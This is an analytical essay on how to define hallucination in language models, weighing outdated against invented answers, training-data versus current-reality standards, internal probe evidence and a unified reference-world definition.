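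The best evidence for the premise about harm concerns voting. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested models from six companies for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. In June 2026 they asked each model 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten American states, in English and Spanish, with web search on. They checked the replies against official sources and used separate codes for outdated and inaccurate ones. A reply was outdated if it presented "prior-cycle logistics or recently changed laws as current guidance".

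Of the 900 English replies, 6% were outdated and another 6% were otherwise inaccurate. De la Fuente and colleagues added the two figures and concluded that 12% of replies could seriously mislead users and affect their ability to vote. They picked the ten states partly for recent changes in election rules, so the share of outdated replies is probably higher than it would be for the country as a whole.

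Two mistakes by Meta's Muse Spark show why it makes sense to add outdated answers to those that were never right. It gave the date of Arizona's primary as 4 August, which had been right until the state moved the election to 21 July. It also gave the date of the 2026 general election as 4 November, which had never been right, since the election was on 3 November. A voter who trusted either date would have arrived after the polls closed. States United's *AI and Elections* likewise warns that a reply based on the wrong year, the wrong state or an outdated source can make a voter miss a deadline or go to the wrong polling place.

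The same study also shows that a reply can be harmful without being false. Another 16% of the English replies were incomplete or unclear. Their central answers were correct, but a voter who followed one could still have a ballot rejected or miss a deadline, for instance because the reply left out a required step. False replies can also be fairly harmless. All six models gave at least some users the outdated rule that Pennsylvania could reject a mail-in ballot merely because the voter had left the date off the envelope or written the wrong one. A 2025 court ruling had ended that rule, but a voter who still believed in it would probably date the envelope with care.

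Where a false answer comes from can also affect how easily a user discovers the mistake. Arizona lets voters correct a mismatched signature after election day. Every model except Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old limit of five business days, but the limit for 2026 was five calendar days. After an election on Tuesday 3 November, the old rule gives a deadline of Tuesday 10 November, but the real deadline was Sunday 8 November. A voter who checked one chatbot against another would most likely have got the same wrong answer twice. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that up-to-date information was hard for all the models to find. Models from different companies are less likely to invent the same false deadline than to repeat the same outdated one.

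The premise about harm is roughly right for an individual voter who has already relied on the answer, but it is too simple as a general rule. Even if it were exactly right, the conclusion would not follow, because the premises show only that an outdated answer can do the same damage as an invented one. Calling the outdated answer a hallucination also requires assuming that the word should group answers by their effect on the user. Researchers who want to know why models go wrong may prefer to group answers by cause, as doctors distinguish malaria from flu although both cause fever.

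The argument also covers far more than outdated answers. Arithmetic slips, misreadings of documents and errors copied from training data are all false, so they would all be hallucinations, and "hallucination" would just mean "false claim". Some people, including Horokh and Rizzo, accept this. Kim and colleagues accept most of it but exclude errors where the model expresses doubt. They also cite a study of researchers' views in which about 40% preferred the term "fabrication". That term suits the Cape Town answer, which the model made up, but not the Tokyo answer.

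### A resignation overnight

Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, when Anna Berg is prime minister of her country. On a Monday in December 2026, a user asks who the prime minister is and the model answers "Anna Berg". She still holds the office, so the answer is true. She resigns that night, and her deputy takes over at once. On Tuesday another user asks the same question and gets the same answer. Under the current-reality definition, only Tuesday's answer is a hallucination.

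One objection is that the model hasn't changed. Its weights are the same, and given the same prompt, its computation can be identical. A developer comparing complete records of the two runs would then find nothing to fix in one that wasn't also in the other. If hallucination is a fault in a model, it seems odd that a politician's decision can cause it.

Philosophers call this kind of change a Cambridge change. The standard example is Xanthippe, who became a widow when Socrates died in prison, even if nothing happened to her at that moment. "Widow" is still a good word, but it describes someone's relation to the rest of the world, so nobody can tell whether it applies to Xanthippe by examining her alone.

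Defenders of the current-reality definition can say the same about "hallucination". On their view, the word describes an answer given on a particular occasion, and Monday's answer and Tuesday's are separate events. Monday's answer doesn't become a hallucination when Berg resigns, just as a newspaper that called her prime minister on Monday morning didn't print an error. Tuesday's answer is a hallucination from the start. The model has begun to hallucinate in the sense that a printed timetable begins to give wrong times when the railway changes its schedule.

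*A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) describes a very similar real case. A passage about the National Hockey League gave an outdated number of teams, because a new team had joined in 2021. Human annotators marked the number as non-factual. The paper's automatic method, which questions the model and uses no outside source, labeled it factual because it agreed with what the model had learned. The paper calls this a hallucination caused by outdated data and concludes that methods of this kind can't detect it, since they look for inconsistencies in the model and this error produces none.

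Both sides can use this case. Researchers applied the word "hallucination" to a claim that became false because a hockey league expanded. But if this kind of error leaves no inconsistency in the model, that is a reason to give it a different name.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, looked for traces of outdated knowledge inside six models. They collected dated records of who had held positions such as head of a government or coach of a football club. They called a fact "drifted" if the holder at the model's cutoff differed from the holder on the day they downloaded the records. This label doesn't depend on what the model learned, so Berg's office would become a drifted fact overnight even for a model whose training data never mentioned her.

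They then trained a simple classifier to predict drift from a model's internal activity as it began its answer. Given one fact that had drifted and one that hadn't, the classifier scored the drifted one higher 80% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. Existing methods based on correctness, uncertainty or consistency did so 49% to 56% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

Another of their classifiers separated two kinds of wrong answer about drifted facts. In one kind, the model named someone who had held the position before its cutoff. When asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach. In the other kind, the name matched nobody in the records. Given one answer of each kind, the classifier told them apart 96% of the time on average. A few of the unmatched names may belong to people who held the position but are missing from the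 records. Still, the result suggests that old answers and invented ones look different inside these models, which supports researchers who want separate words for them.

However, the classifier doesn't help distinguish Monday from Tuesday, because it uses only the model's internal activity. If that activity is the same on both days, so is the score. At most, the classifier can pick out facts that are likely to have changed. Elbadry and colleagues also kept only years in which one holder served the whole year, so that every question had a single right answer. This would exclude the year of Berg's resignation from their data.

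A change in the world can also make an old answer true again. Li and colleagues' example of outdatedness was a model that named Donald Trump as president. Trump returned to office in January 2025, so the same answer is now correct. Vu and colleagues noticed a similar case with the Emmy for best drama. *Succession* won in 2020 and was again the latest winner when they wrote, so a model trained in 2021 could answer correctly without knowing about the later award. Under the current-reality definition, the old model has stopped hallucinating about the presidency, although nobody has corrected it. A defender can accept this, because the definition concerns whether a claim is true, not how the model arrived at it. But a fall in hallucinations, so defined, needn't reflect any improvement in the model.

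### Can a true claim become false?

The model used the same words on Monday and Tuesday, but philosophers of language disagree about whether it made the same claim. They use the word *proposition* for what a person asserts or believes, the thing that is true or false. According to *temporalism*, "Anna Berg is prime minister" expresses the same proposition on both days, and this proposition was true on Monday and false on Tuesday. According to *eternalism*, the time is part of the proposition. Monday's sentence means that Berg is prime minister on that Monday, which will always be true. Tuesday's sentence expresses a different proposition, which was never true. (Another philosophical view called eternalism, that the past and the future are as real as the present, is a separate matter.)

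Ordinary speech seems to support temporalism, since people say things like "that was true yesterday, but it isn't any more". Arthur Prior, who founded the logic of tenses, treated "it was the case that" as a phrase that attaches to a present-tense sentence, much as "not" does. David Kaplan argued that if the phrase attaches to a proposition, that proposition must be able to be true at one time and false at another, or adding the phrase would be pointless. Eternalists can reply that tenses refer to times directly. "Berg was prime minister" then means that there is some earlier time at which she is prime minister, and no proposition has to change its truth value.

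Mark Richard raised a well-known objection to temporalism in 1981. Suppose that Mary believed during Nixon's presidency that Nixon was president, and that she still believes everything she believed then. If what she believed was a proposition that doesn't specify a time, she must still believe that Nixon is president. But she can keep her old belief about those years and know that Nixon has left office. The model that answers "Anna Berg" on Tuesday applies an old answer to a new date, which is the mistake Mary avoids.

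The current-reality definition works on either side of this dispute. A temporalist would say the model repeats a claim that has become false, while an eternalist would say it makes a new claim that was false all along. Both agree that the claim is false on Tuesday, so it counts as a hallucination.

The dispute does affect how to describe an outdated answer. Calling it "once true and no longer true" is literally correct only if temporalism is right. An eternalist would say that the same sentence used to express a truth. The dispute also affects the rival view that outdated answers are not hallucinations because they agree with the training data. Text from September 2023 supports the claim that Berg is prime minister in September 2023. If Tuesday's claim is about a day in December 2026, the old text doesn't state it, and supports it only if we assume that she would stay in office. So anyone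 who says that the answer agrees with the training data must either treat the claim as undated or allow the model to make that assumption.

Elbadry and colleagues' notation can express both dated and undated claims. They write φ for an undated pairing such as "United States, head of government", and a*(φ, t) for the answer on record at time t. The answer for φ changes whenever someone new takes office. A query adds a time to φ, as in "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?", so its answer never changes. Llama 2 answered this query with Tom Wolf, the governor at its September 2022 cutoff, but Josh Shapiro held the office in 2024. Because the question specifies the year, "Wolf" is wrong no matter when someone asks the question.

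### Answers with a date attached

A model can also put the date in its answer. "As of September 2023, Anna Berg is prime minister" is a claim about September 2023, and her resignation three years later doesn't make it false. Small changes in wording therefore change the verdict under the current-reality definition:

| The model's words | Monday | Tuesday, after the resignation |
|---|---|---|
| "Anna Berg is prime minister." | True | False |
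| "As of September 2023, Anna Berg is prime minister." | True | True |
| "Anna Berg was prime minister in September 2023 and still is." | True | False |
| "Unless she has left office since September 2023, Anna Berg is prime minister." | True | Not false, since she has left |

Anyone who marks an answer has to keep such qualifications. Liu and colleagues point out that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, and that a marker who splits an answer into claims should not merge them. The same applies to dates. A marker who shortens the answer in the second row of the table to "Anna Berg is prime minister" would count it as a hallucination on Tuesday, even though the model didn't say that.

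A true dated claim can still be a poor answer, because the user asked about now. In their strict marking, Vu and colleagues accepted a reply that began "As of my knowledge cutoff date in September 2021" only when it was evident that nothing had changed since. By that rule, the dated answer about Berg fails on Tuesday because it leaves the user's question unanswered. It is not a hallucination under the current-reality definition, which covers only false claims. Vu and colleagues equate strict marking with "no hallucination", which hides this difference.

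Adding a date to an answer also doesn't express doubt about it. Kim and colleagues call a reply confident unless it openly expresses uncertainty, so a reply qualified only by "as of September 2023" would still count as confident. The date does show how old the information is, which is often enough to make a careful reader check, but a hurried reader may take the reply to mean that Berg is still in office.

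Adding the date works only if the date is right. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* reports that Llama 2 tends to answer from data of earlier years, such as 2019, even though its training data ran to 2022. If a country changed its prime minister in 2021, such a model might begin its answer with "As of 2022" but give the name from 2019. That answer was never true, whereas the same name without a date would have been merely outdated.

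## Hallucination as inconsistency with training data or prompt

Under the current-reality definition, the model's answer became a hallucination when Anna Berg resigned, even though neither the model nor its answer had changed. The *source-consistency definition* avoids this by counting a claim as a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the model's training data or the text in its prompt. The model's training data ends in September 2023 and names Berg as prime minister, so neither Monday's answer nor Tuesday's is a hallucination, although Tuesday's is false.

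Bang and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They use *factuality* for agreement with established facts and reserve "hallucination" for conflict with what the model had access to. An answer can pass one of these tests and fail the other:

| | The training data supports it | Nothing in the data or prompt supports it |
|---|---|---|
| True when the model answers | "Canberra is the capital of Australia" | A stranger's birthday, guessed correctly |
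| False when the model answers | "Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics", in December 2024 | "Cape Town hosted the latest Summer Olympics" |

Hallucinations are the answers in the bottom row under the current-reality definition and those in the right-hand column under the source-consistency definition. The two definitions give the same result for Canberra and Cape Town but different results for Tokyo and the birthday.

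### What counts as support

Two statements are normally inconsistent if they can't both be true, but Bang and colleagues need a broader sense that, in effect, includes any claim that nothing in the training data supports. One of their test questions asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that doesn't exist. A model that praises the store's unique collection of novels doesn't contradict its training data, since no text there mentions the store, but Bang and colleagues still call the reply a hallucination.

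Taken literally, a definition of hallucination as output that the training data or prompt doesn't support would cover a lot of ordinary reasoning. Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, points out that no training set can contain every sum, such as 14159 + 26535 = 40694. A model that adds these numbers correctly hasn't made anything up, even if the result appears nowhere in its training text. The definition therefore has to count a claim as supported if it follows from the data, even if the data doesn't state it.

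Under this definition, the Tokyo answer counts as consistent only because the user's question gives no date. If the prompt gave the date as December 2024, "Paris" would follow from the schedule in the training data (barring a cancellation), and "Tokyo" would conflict with it.

Bang and colleagues don't count a claim as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. But training data that ends in 2023 also includes news reports from 2010 that call Barack Obama the president. By this rule, a model that named Obama as the current president would not be hallucinating, even though its training data also covers his two successors. The obvious fix is to read each text as a statement about its own date and require present-tense answers to match the data as of the cutoff. "Barack Obama" would then count as a hallucination, while "Anna Berg" still would not.

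The prompt takes priority when it disagrees with the training data. If a document in the prompt places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the answer "Mars" conflicts with the training data but isn't a hallucination, because Bang and colleagues compare a claim with the training data only when the prompt neither supports nor refutes it.

### Why leave truth out?

Deciding whether a claim is true requires some authority outside the model, and Bang and colleagues note that people may disagree about what that authority should be. The training data and the prompt don't change after the model answers, so a grader who uses them doesn't need to keep up with current events or settle disputes. If the training data contains evidence for a controversial statement, Bang and colleagues don't count the statement as a hallucination, whether or not it is true.

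They describe this standard as internal to the model, which is a little misleading, because a model can fail to learn a fact in its training data. If it then makes up an answer, it hallucinates under this definition, even though it had no way to produce the right one. The standard is internal only in that each model has its own. A model trained on text from 2025 would hallucinate by giving the Tokyo answer, while a model with a 2023 cutoff would not.

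The other main reason is practical. A model that abstains when it has low confidence invents less but gains no knowledge, whereas retrieval can supply facts that the model lacks. If a single score covered both invention and missing knowledge, a developer couldn't tell which had improved. That is a good reason to measure them separately, but it doesn't show which should be called hallucination. A researcher could accept the argument and still speak of "outdated hallucinations" and "invented hallucinations".

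Earlier usage of the term doesn't settle that question either. Bang and colleagues present their definition as a return to the older idea of output unfaithful to a source, but Liu and colleagues observe that, in practice, researchers had already stretched "source" to include general knowledge of the world.

### Three tests of unsupported answers

Bang and colleagues built three tests of hallucination as they define it and ran them on 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier. They couldn't inspect the models' training data, so for two of the tests, PreciseWikiQA and LongWiki, they used Wikipedia instead, assuming that most developers train on it.

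PreciseWikiQA has 5,000 short questions, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. For each run, a language model writes new questions and an answer key from sections of well-rated Wikipedia articles, so later models can't have memorised them. The answers should all be in the training data, so the test also measures how often a model wrongly declines to answer.

In LongWiki, the tested model has to write at least a paragraph, for instance about the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. A language model splits each reply into claims, which are then checked for support in Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues left out web search because its results would show whether a claim is true today, not whether it matches what the tested model learned.

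NonExistentRefusal tests models on nearly 10,000 things that don't exist. Some names combine parts of real species or medicine names, like the animal "Penapis lusitanica". Language models generated the others, such as "Storyhouse". A model fails if it answers as if the thing were real.

| Model | Short questions declined | Wrong, as a share of short questions attempted | Claims in long answers with support | Invented things treated as real |
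|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 71% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 27% | 57% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 56% | 57% | 37% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 81% | 39% | 86% |

GPT-4o answered the most short questions correctly, 53%, but it also answered about 43% of them incorrectly. Llama 3.1 405B got only about 12% wrong, because it declined to answer more than half. It was also the best of the 13 models at recognising that something doesn't exist. Knowing a lot and not making things up are evidently different skills, as Bang and colleagues' distinction suggests. Every model did worse on the mixed names than on the others. GPT-4o treated 66% of the mixed names as real but only 19% of the invented businesses, events and products, perhaps because a fake Latin species name is hard to recognise.

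None of the three tests singles out the answers on which the definitions of hallucination disagree. PreciseWikiQA has an answer key and is restricted to questions whose answers probably appeared in the model's training data. Bang and colleagues found that it ranks models much as SimpleQA does. An answer marked wrong conflicts with one Wikipedia article, but other training text may support it. NonExistentRefusal fits the training-data definition better, since no truthful text describes a shop that never existed. But details about such a shop are also false, so the current-reality definition would count the same replies as hallucinations.

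### Chang'an and the turkey

Xu also excludes outdated answers, but does so by sorting errors by cause. *Environmental change* occurs when something the system learned is no longer true. Xu's example is a learner who was taught that the capital of China is Chang'an, when it is now Beijing. *False memorization* occurs when a belief differs from information the learner has already seen, as with the many people who misremember Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s. *False generalization* occurs when past experience permits several conclusions and the learner draws a wrong one, as when people inferred from limited observation that the Earth is the centre of the universe.

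Xu counts only false memorization and false generalization as hallucinations and calls the Chang'an answer outdated knowledge. Developers can in principle correct false memorization, because the right answer is in the training data. Xu argues that nobody can eliminate false generalization, because a useful system has to go beyond its data and no finite amount of past data guarantees what comes next. A system that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be little more than a database. A useful system that had learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself, for example, should be able to double 1.

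For a language model, Berg is a better example of environmental change than Chang'an. Chang'an, now called Xi'an, stopped being the imperial capital more than a thousand years ago, and modern training data overwhelmingly gives Beijing as China's capital. A model that answered "Chang'an" would contradict its training data, which is false memorization.

Even then, it is hard to separate hallucination from environmental change. To show why generalization can always fail, Xu uses Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects to be fed every day until the day it is slaughtered. The model that answers "Anna Berg" in December 2026 is similar. Its training texts show her in office up to September 2023, and its answer extends that to a date they don't cover. Described this way, the answer is a false generalization, and so a hallucination on Xu's own terms. It counts as mere environmental change only if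 the model is repeating an old fact rather than drawing a conclusion about today, and temporalists and eternalists disagree about which of these it is doing.

Xu disagrees with Bang and colleagues about whether a lucky guess is a hallucination. Xu's account covers false memorization and false generalization, which are both errors, so it doesn't count a correct guess at a birthday as a hallucination.

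### Right by luck

The best defence of calling a true answer a hallucination, perverse as that sounds, is that we can tell little from the truth of one answer about how the model reached it. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), which centres on this point, studied two language models that could call a tool to get missing information before they answered. Each prompt belonged to two hidden versions of the world that the model couldn't tell apart. An answer given without the missing information would be right in one version and wrong in the other.

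One experiment had 64 cases in which a model needed more evidence. In 21 of them, it gave a definite answer without enough evidence, and 10 of those answers were wrong and 11 were right. An automatic checker, which looked only at whether the visible evidence supported each answer, flagged all 21 and requested the missing evidence. All 10 wrong answers then became right, and the 11 right answers stayed the same but now had support. A checker that looked for false answers would have missed those 11, although the model had also given them without enough evidence.

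The nearly even split results from the design, so it does not show how often unsupported answers are right in ordinary use, which depends on the question. A guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 times, while a guess at a yes-or-no question may be right half the time. Counting lucky answers as hallucinations therefore makes little difference to the results of a test of birthdays, but a large difference to those of a test of yes-or-no questions.

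Philosophers have long distinguished true belief from knowledge on similar grounds. Someone who looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago gets the right time but doesn't know the time. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies this idea of *epistemic luck* to a case in which a model recommended a change to a program. Unlike the birthday guess, the recommendation came with an explanation, but the change made the program faster by a different mechanism. Under the source-consistency definition, the advice might be well supported by the training data even though the explanation was wrong.

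A definition of hallucination can cover answers that are correct by luck as well as false ones. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, defines several types of factual hallucination and adds a special case, *procedural hallucination*, in which every statement in a reply is correct but the model reached the reply through flawed reasoning or without a proper basis in its training data. According to the survey, a model that produces such answers is a concern because it is unpredictable even when it is right.

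### Judging a reply by what the model had

More recently, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, proposed scoring a reply partly by what was available to the model when it answered. Their test has 3,000 questions in four equal groups: fabricated people, places and works; events after the model's cutoff; real but very obscure facts; and a value the researchers blacked out in a document. In most cases the model should admit that it doesn't know.

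A quarter of the score measures whether the model's stated confidence matches its success rate. For the rest, a reply that abstains or hedges earns more (0.75 points) than an unqualified right answer (0.45), and an unqualified wrong answer earns nothing. In the group with blacked-out values, a guess can't count as right even if it matches the hidden value.

Scores for 14 models ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. Nearly every model found the values once Şenol and colleagues had restored them to the documents, so poor reading doesn't explain the gap. The size of the gap is less certain, because the models scored closer together when two people labelled a sample of the replies by hand than when the labels were automatic.

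The scoring is harsh on obscure facts. Models gave unqualified right answers to 24% of those questions, and some of these answers must reflect knowledge, since Şenol and colleagues expected the facts to be hard to recall, not impossible. Şenol and colleagues also differ from Bang and colleagues on outdated answers. If a question concerns something that changed after the cutoff, an unqualified outdated answer scores no higher than an invented one. That makes sense if "what was available" includes the model's age. A model with a 2023 cutoff can't have learned who took office in 2026, but it can have learned that prime ministers change and that people use models long after their cutoffs.

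### Bullshit that happens to be true

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater would drop the word "hallucination". They argued in 2024 that the output of ChatGPT and similar systems is bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reprints the passage where Frankfurt distinguishes bullshit from lies, partly because bullshit "need not be false". In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, the three philosophers accept that ChatGPT is therefore bullshitting "even when it says true things".

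Hicks, Humphries and Slater agree with Bang and colleagues that something is wrong with a correct guess at a birthday. But their objection applies equally to "Canberra", which thousands of training texts support. On their view, ChatGPT produces convincing text and never tries to represent the world, so a well-supported answer comes from the same indifference as an invented one. "Bullshit" therefore describes the kind of system, and it doesn't distinguish Canberra from Tokyo or Tokyo from Cape Town. Researchers who want to count faulty answers need another word as well.

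Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, defines bullshit so that only some answers count. For Fisher, a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, and suitable guardrails can prevent this. The automatic checker in *Why Didn't It Check?* is close to such a guardrail, but it assessed evidence, not truth. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "hallucinate", "confabulate" and "bullshit", arguing that none of these mental metaphors helps anyone understand why chatbots get facts wrong.

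### Myths, private data and misled users

The most serious problem for the source-consistency definition is that training data contains many falsehoods. *HALoGEN* (2025) traces models' false statements back to training texts. Sometimes the data contained the correct fact and the model still got it wrong. Sometimes it contained the falsehood, or a statement that the model took out of context, and sometimes it contained neither the truth nor the falsehood. *HALoGEN* counts all of these as hallucinations. It also notes that the same data may include both news articles saying Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites saying he was born in Kenya. If a model answers "Kenya", part of its training data supports the answer, so it isn't hallucinating under Bang and colleagues' rule.

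Bang and colleagues accept this. They don't count TruthfulQA, a well-known test based on common misconceptions, as a hallucination test, partly because many of the errors it finds are human falsehoods that models have learned. A defender can add that the remedies differ here too. A developer might clean the data to stop a model repeating a myth, but that wouldn't stop it inventing bookstores.

Strangely, a developer could still lower a model's hallucination rate under this rule simply by training it on more false text. Suppose someone publishes a detailed web page about the Storyhouse bookstore, and a developer trains the next model on it. If the new model praises the shop's novels in the same words as the old one, its reply no longer counts as a hallucination, even though the shop still doesn't exist.

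A stricter rule might require most of the data to support a claim, but some myths are more widespread than their corrections. Another might give reliable texts more weight, but someone would have to decide which texts are reliable. The definition must therefore either allow some repeated myths or depend on the outside authority it was meant to avoid.

A more practical objection is that outsiders usually can't inspect the data. Even a developer with full access would find it hard to show that nothing in trillions of words supports a claim, since the support might be a paraphrase or follow from several texts together. Defenders of the definition can fairly reply that a property may be well defined and still hard to measure. Made-up names avoid this problem for one kind of question, and some developers publish their training data. But a user who asks a commercial chatbot who hosted the Olympics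 can look up the answer in a minute, and has no comparable way to check the chatbot's training data.

Users may feel that the distinction between hallucinated and outdated answers doesn't matter. A voter who misses an election because a model gave an outdated date is harmed even if that date was once correct. Bang and colleagues don't claim that outdated answers are harmless, and they want researchers to measure factuality too, with separate tests. That adequately answers the objection as long as someone reports both results. If a company published only a hallucination rate in Bang and colleagues' sense, its figures would leave out every outdated answer.

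### Do outdated and invented answers differ inside a model?

So far the distinction between outdated and invented answers has depended on the training data. The distinction would be more useful to researchers who study causes if the two kinds of answer also differed inside the model. Elbadry and colleagues, whose classifiers were discussed earlier with Berg's resignation, provide the most direct evidence on this.

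They took dated records from Wikidata, an open database, and wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts. Each question asks who held a position in a particular year between 2010 and 2026. The positions are of four kinds: head of government, head coach, chair of an organisation and owner. Elbadry and colleagues put the questions to six open models and analysed five categories of answer. Suppose A coached a team until 2020, B coached it from 2020 to 2023, and C has coached it since. A user asks who coaches it in 2026:

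| Model's cutoff | Answer | Category | Support in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | C | Stable-correct | Yes, as of the cutoff |
| 2024 | A or B | Anachronism | Only in older texts |
| 2022 | B | Obsolete-current | Yes, as of the cutoff |
| 2022 | A | Stale-recall | Only in older texts |
| 2022 | D, who never coached the team | Confabulation | None |

The added last column applies the source-consistency definition, assuming the training data covers the team. "Confabulation" here means that the name matches nobody in the records, whereas Kim and colleagues used the word for an error that persists through every rewording of the question.

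As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The classifier that detects changed facts is a *linear probe*, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. Elbadry and colleagues trained the probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%.

The probe's success rate of 80% to 93% is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.80 to 0.93, where random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Confidence-based methods stayed close to 0.5 because models often give outdated answers with high confidence. A filter for uncertain answers missed 55% of stale-recall answers.

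Elbadry and colleagues checked several uninteresting reasons why the probe might have succeeded. A question about 2026 is more likely to concern a changed fact than a question about 2012, so a probe could use the year alone as a hint. They therefore used only questions about years after each model's cutoff. When they included all years, the AUROC rose to between 0.94 and 0.98, which suggests that the year does help the probe.

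The probe might also have learned merely that some positions change hands often. To test this, they calculated the chance of a change from each position's history:

s = 1 − exp(−ρ(t − τ))

Here ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff, t is the year in the question and τ is the cutoff. For a position whose holder changes every four years, ρ is 0.25, and two years after the cutoff s is about 0.39. This simple formula reached an AUROC of 0.71, better than any of the confidence-based methods, but the probe reached 0.91 on the same questions.

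In another check, two models with different cutoffs received identical questions about facts that had changed between the two dates. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons. This suggests that the signal depends on what each model learned, but part of the difference may come from the probes, because each model had its own probe, trained with labels based on that model's cutoff.

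These results come from fairly small models, with two to nine billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. Much larger current models may behave differently. The four kinds of position are less of a limitation, because Elbadry and colleagues also built a set with 18 kinds of relation. A probe trained on 17 of them and tested on the remaining one still averaged 0.82.

The separate probe that distinguished stale-recall answers from confabulations is more directly relevant to the choice of definition. Its AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 across the six models. The lowest figure, for Qwen 2.5, is also the least certain, because that model gave only 18 stale-recall answers in the dataset. Besides the problem of gaps in Wikidata's records, the probe may partly have been detecting how well known a position is. Elbadry and colleagues illustrate stale recall with Paris Saint-Germain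 and confabulation with NK Lokomotiva, a much less famous club. If models mostly invent names for obscure clubs, a probe that detected obscurity would also score well.

Whether a name is outdated or invented barely affects how the model produces it. Elbadry and colleagues measured how much certain layers pushed the model towards its answer and found nearly the same pattern for both, with an average correlation of 0.94. A developer with access to the activations may still be able to tell the two apart, but a user who sees only the reply has little evidence to distinguish them.

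The comparison also leaves out obsolete-current answers, which are the most disputed. These answers, such as "Tokyo" and "Anna Berg", were still correct at the model's cutoff. By contrast, a stale-recall answer names someone who had left before the cutoff, so the training data may well have included a successor's name. The probe that separated old names from invented ones was trained and tested without obsolete-current answers. It may well work on them too, since in both categories the model gives a name that was once right, but that is an extrapolation from the results.

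## Stating which world an answer is judged against

Bang and colleagues and defenders of the current-reality definition can agree on what happened in the world and on what the training data contained. They disagree only about which of the two to compare the Tokyo answer with. Liu and colleagues think that much of the confusion about hallucination comes from this kind of disagreement. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (December 2025, revised June 2026), they argue that every definition assumes some source of truth, usually without naming it. For example, Horokh and Rizzo define a hallucination as false information but don't say which facts make it false. Liu and colleagues propose a general definition that requires researchers to name their source of truth.

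### The parts of the definition

The definition has five parts:

- The *reference world*, W, is the body of facts that settles what is true. Formally, it consists of a set S of possible states of the world, a set H of possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs) and rules R for which states and histories can go together.
- The *view*, V, is the part of W that the model can see when it answers, such as a document in the prompt.
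- The *conflict policy*, P, determines which source wins when two disagree, for example "the document overrides general knowledge".
- The *truth function*, T, takes the user's input x and a claim c and returns true, false or unknown. Its result depends on W and P.
- C(y) is the set of claims that a user can observe in the model's output y.

An output y contains a hallucination with respect to W and P if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y).

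A single false claim makes a reply a hallucination, so the definition sorts replies into two groups and doesn't measure how bad they are. Longer replies are more likely to count as hallucinations. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, a reply with 50 claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one false claim. A reply of "I don't know" makes no claim about the world, so it can't be a hallucination.

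V doesn't appear in the final test, so it helps to explain why a model made a false claim but doesn't affect whether the claim is false. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and a model with no documents to consult names Haruki Murakami. V is empty, but the claim is still false in W.

### An earnings report and a missing button

Liu and colleagues apply the definition to a summary of an invented news article. The article reports that TechCorp had quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts expected, and that its chief executive, Jane Smith, blamed the shortfall on supply problems in Southeast Asia. The model's summary gives the right revenue but adds that TechCorp exceeded expectations and that Smith praised its strong performance. W is the article, all of which the model can see, and P is the rule that outside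 knowledge does not override it. T returns true for the revenue and false for the other two claims, so those two are hallucinations.

The verdict on Smith's praise is less obvious than the one on expectations. The article doesn't contradict the claim that Smith praised the company, and an executive could blame suppliers and praise performance in the same speech. The claim is false only because R includes a rule that the article is a complete account of the events. Without that rule, T should return "unknown", which doesn't count as a hallucination.

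The other example involves an agent, a model that can act on web pages. A user tells it to click "Submit" on a payment form, but the form has only two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent says it will click the Submit button and tries to click one with the identifier "submit-btn". W is the page's code, and under P, the code overrides the user's instruction. The agent hallucinates because its action implies that a button with that identifier exists, when none does.

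Liu and colleagues also mark as false the claim that a Submit button is available, but whether it is false depends on what "Submit" means. In HTML, a button inside a form submits the form by default, so "Confirm Payment" is a submit button in the programmer's sense. Even when W is completely specified, someone still has to decide which claims an output makes.

The example also shows how hallucination differs from other failures of agents. An agent with correct beliefs about the page can still make a *planning error*, by choosing a bad action, or an *instruction-following error*, by ignoring the goal. Suppose the agent clicks "Cancel". If it wrote that this button would complete the payment, it hallucinated. If it described both buttons correctly and clicked "Cancel" anyway, it made one of the other errors. If it clicked without comment, an observer can't tell which error it made. The distinction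 is therefore useful mainly for agents that explain themselves, and only if their explanations are accurate.

### The Tokyo answer in two worlds

Whether the Tokyo answer is a hallucination depends on W, even when the question, answer and model stay the same. If W is the training data at the cutoff of September 2023, T returns true for "Tokyo", so the answer is not a hallucination. If W is the world in December 2024, when the user asks, T returns false, so the answer is a hallucination.

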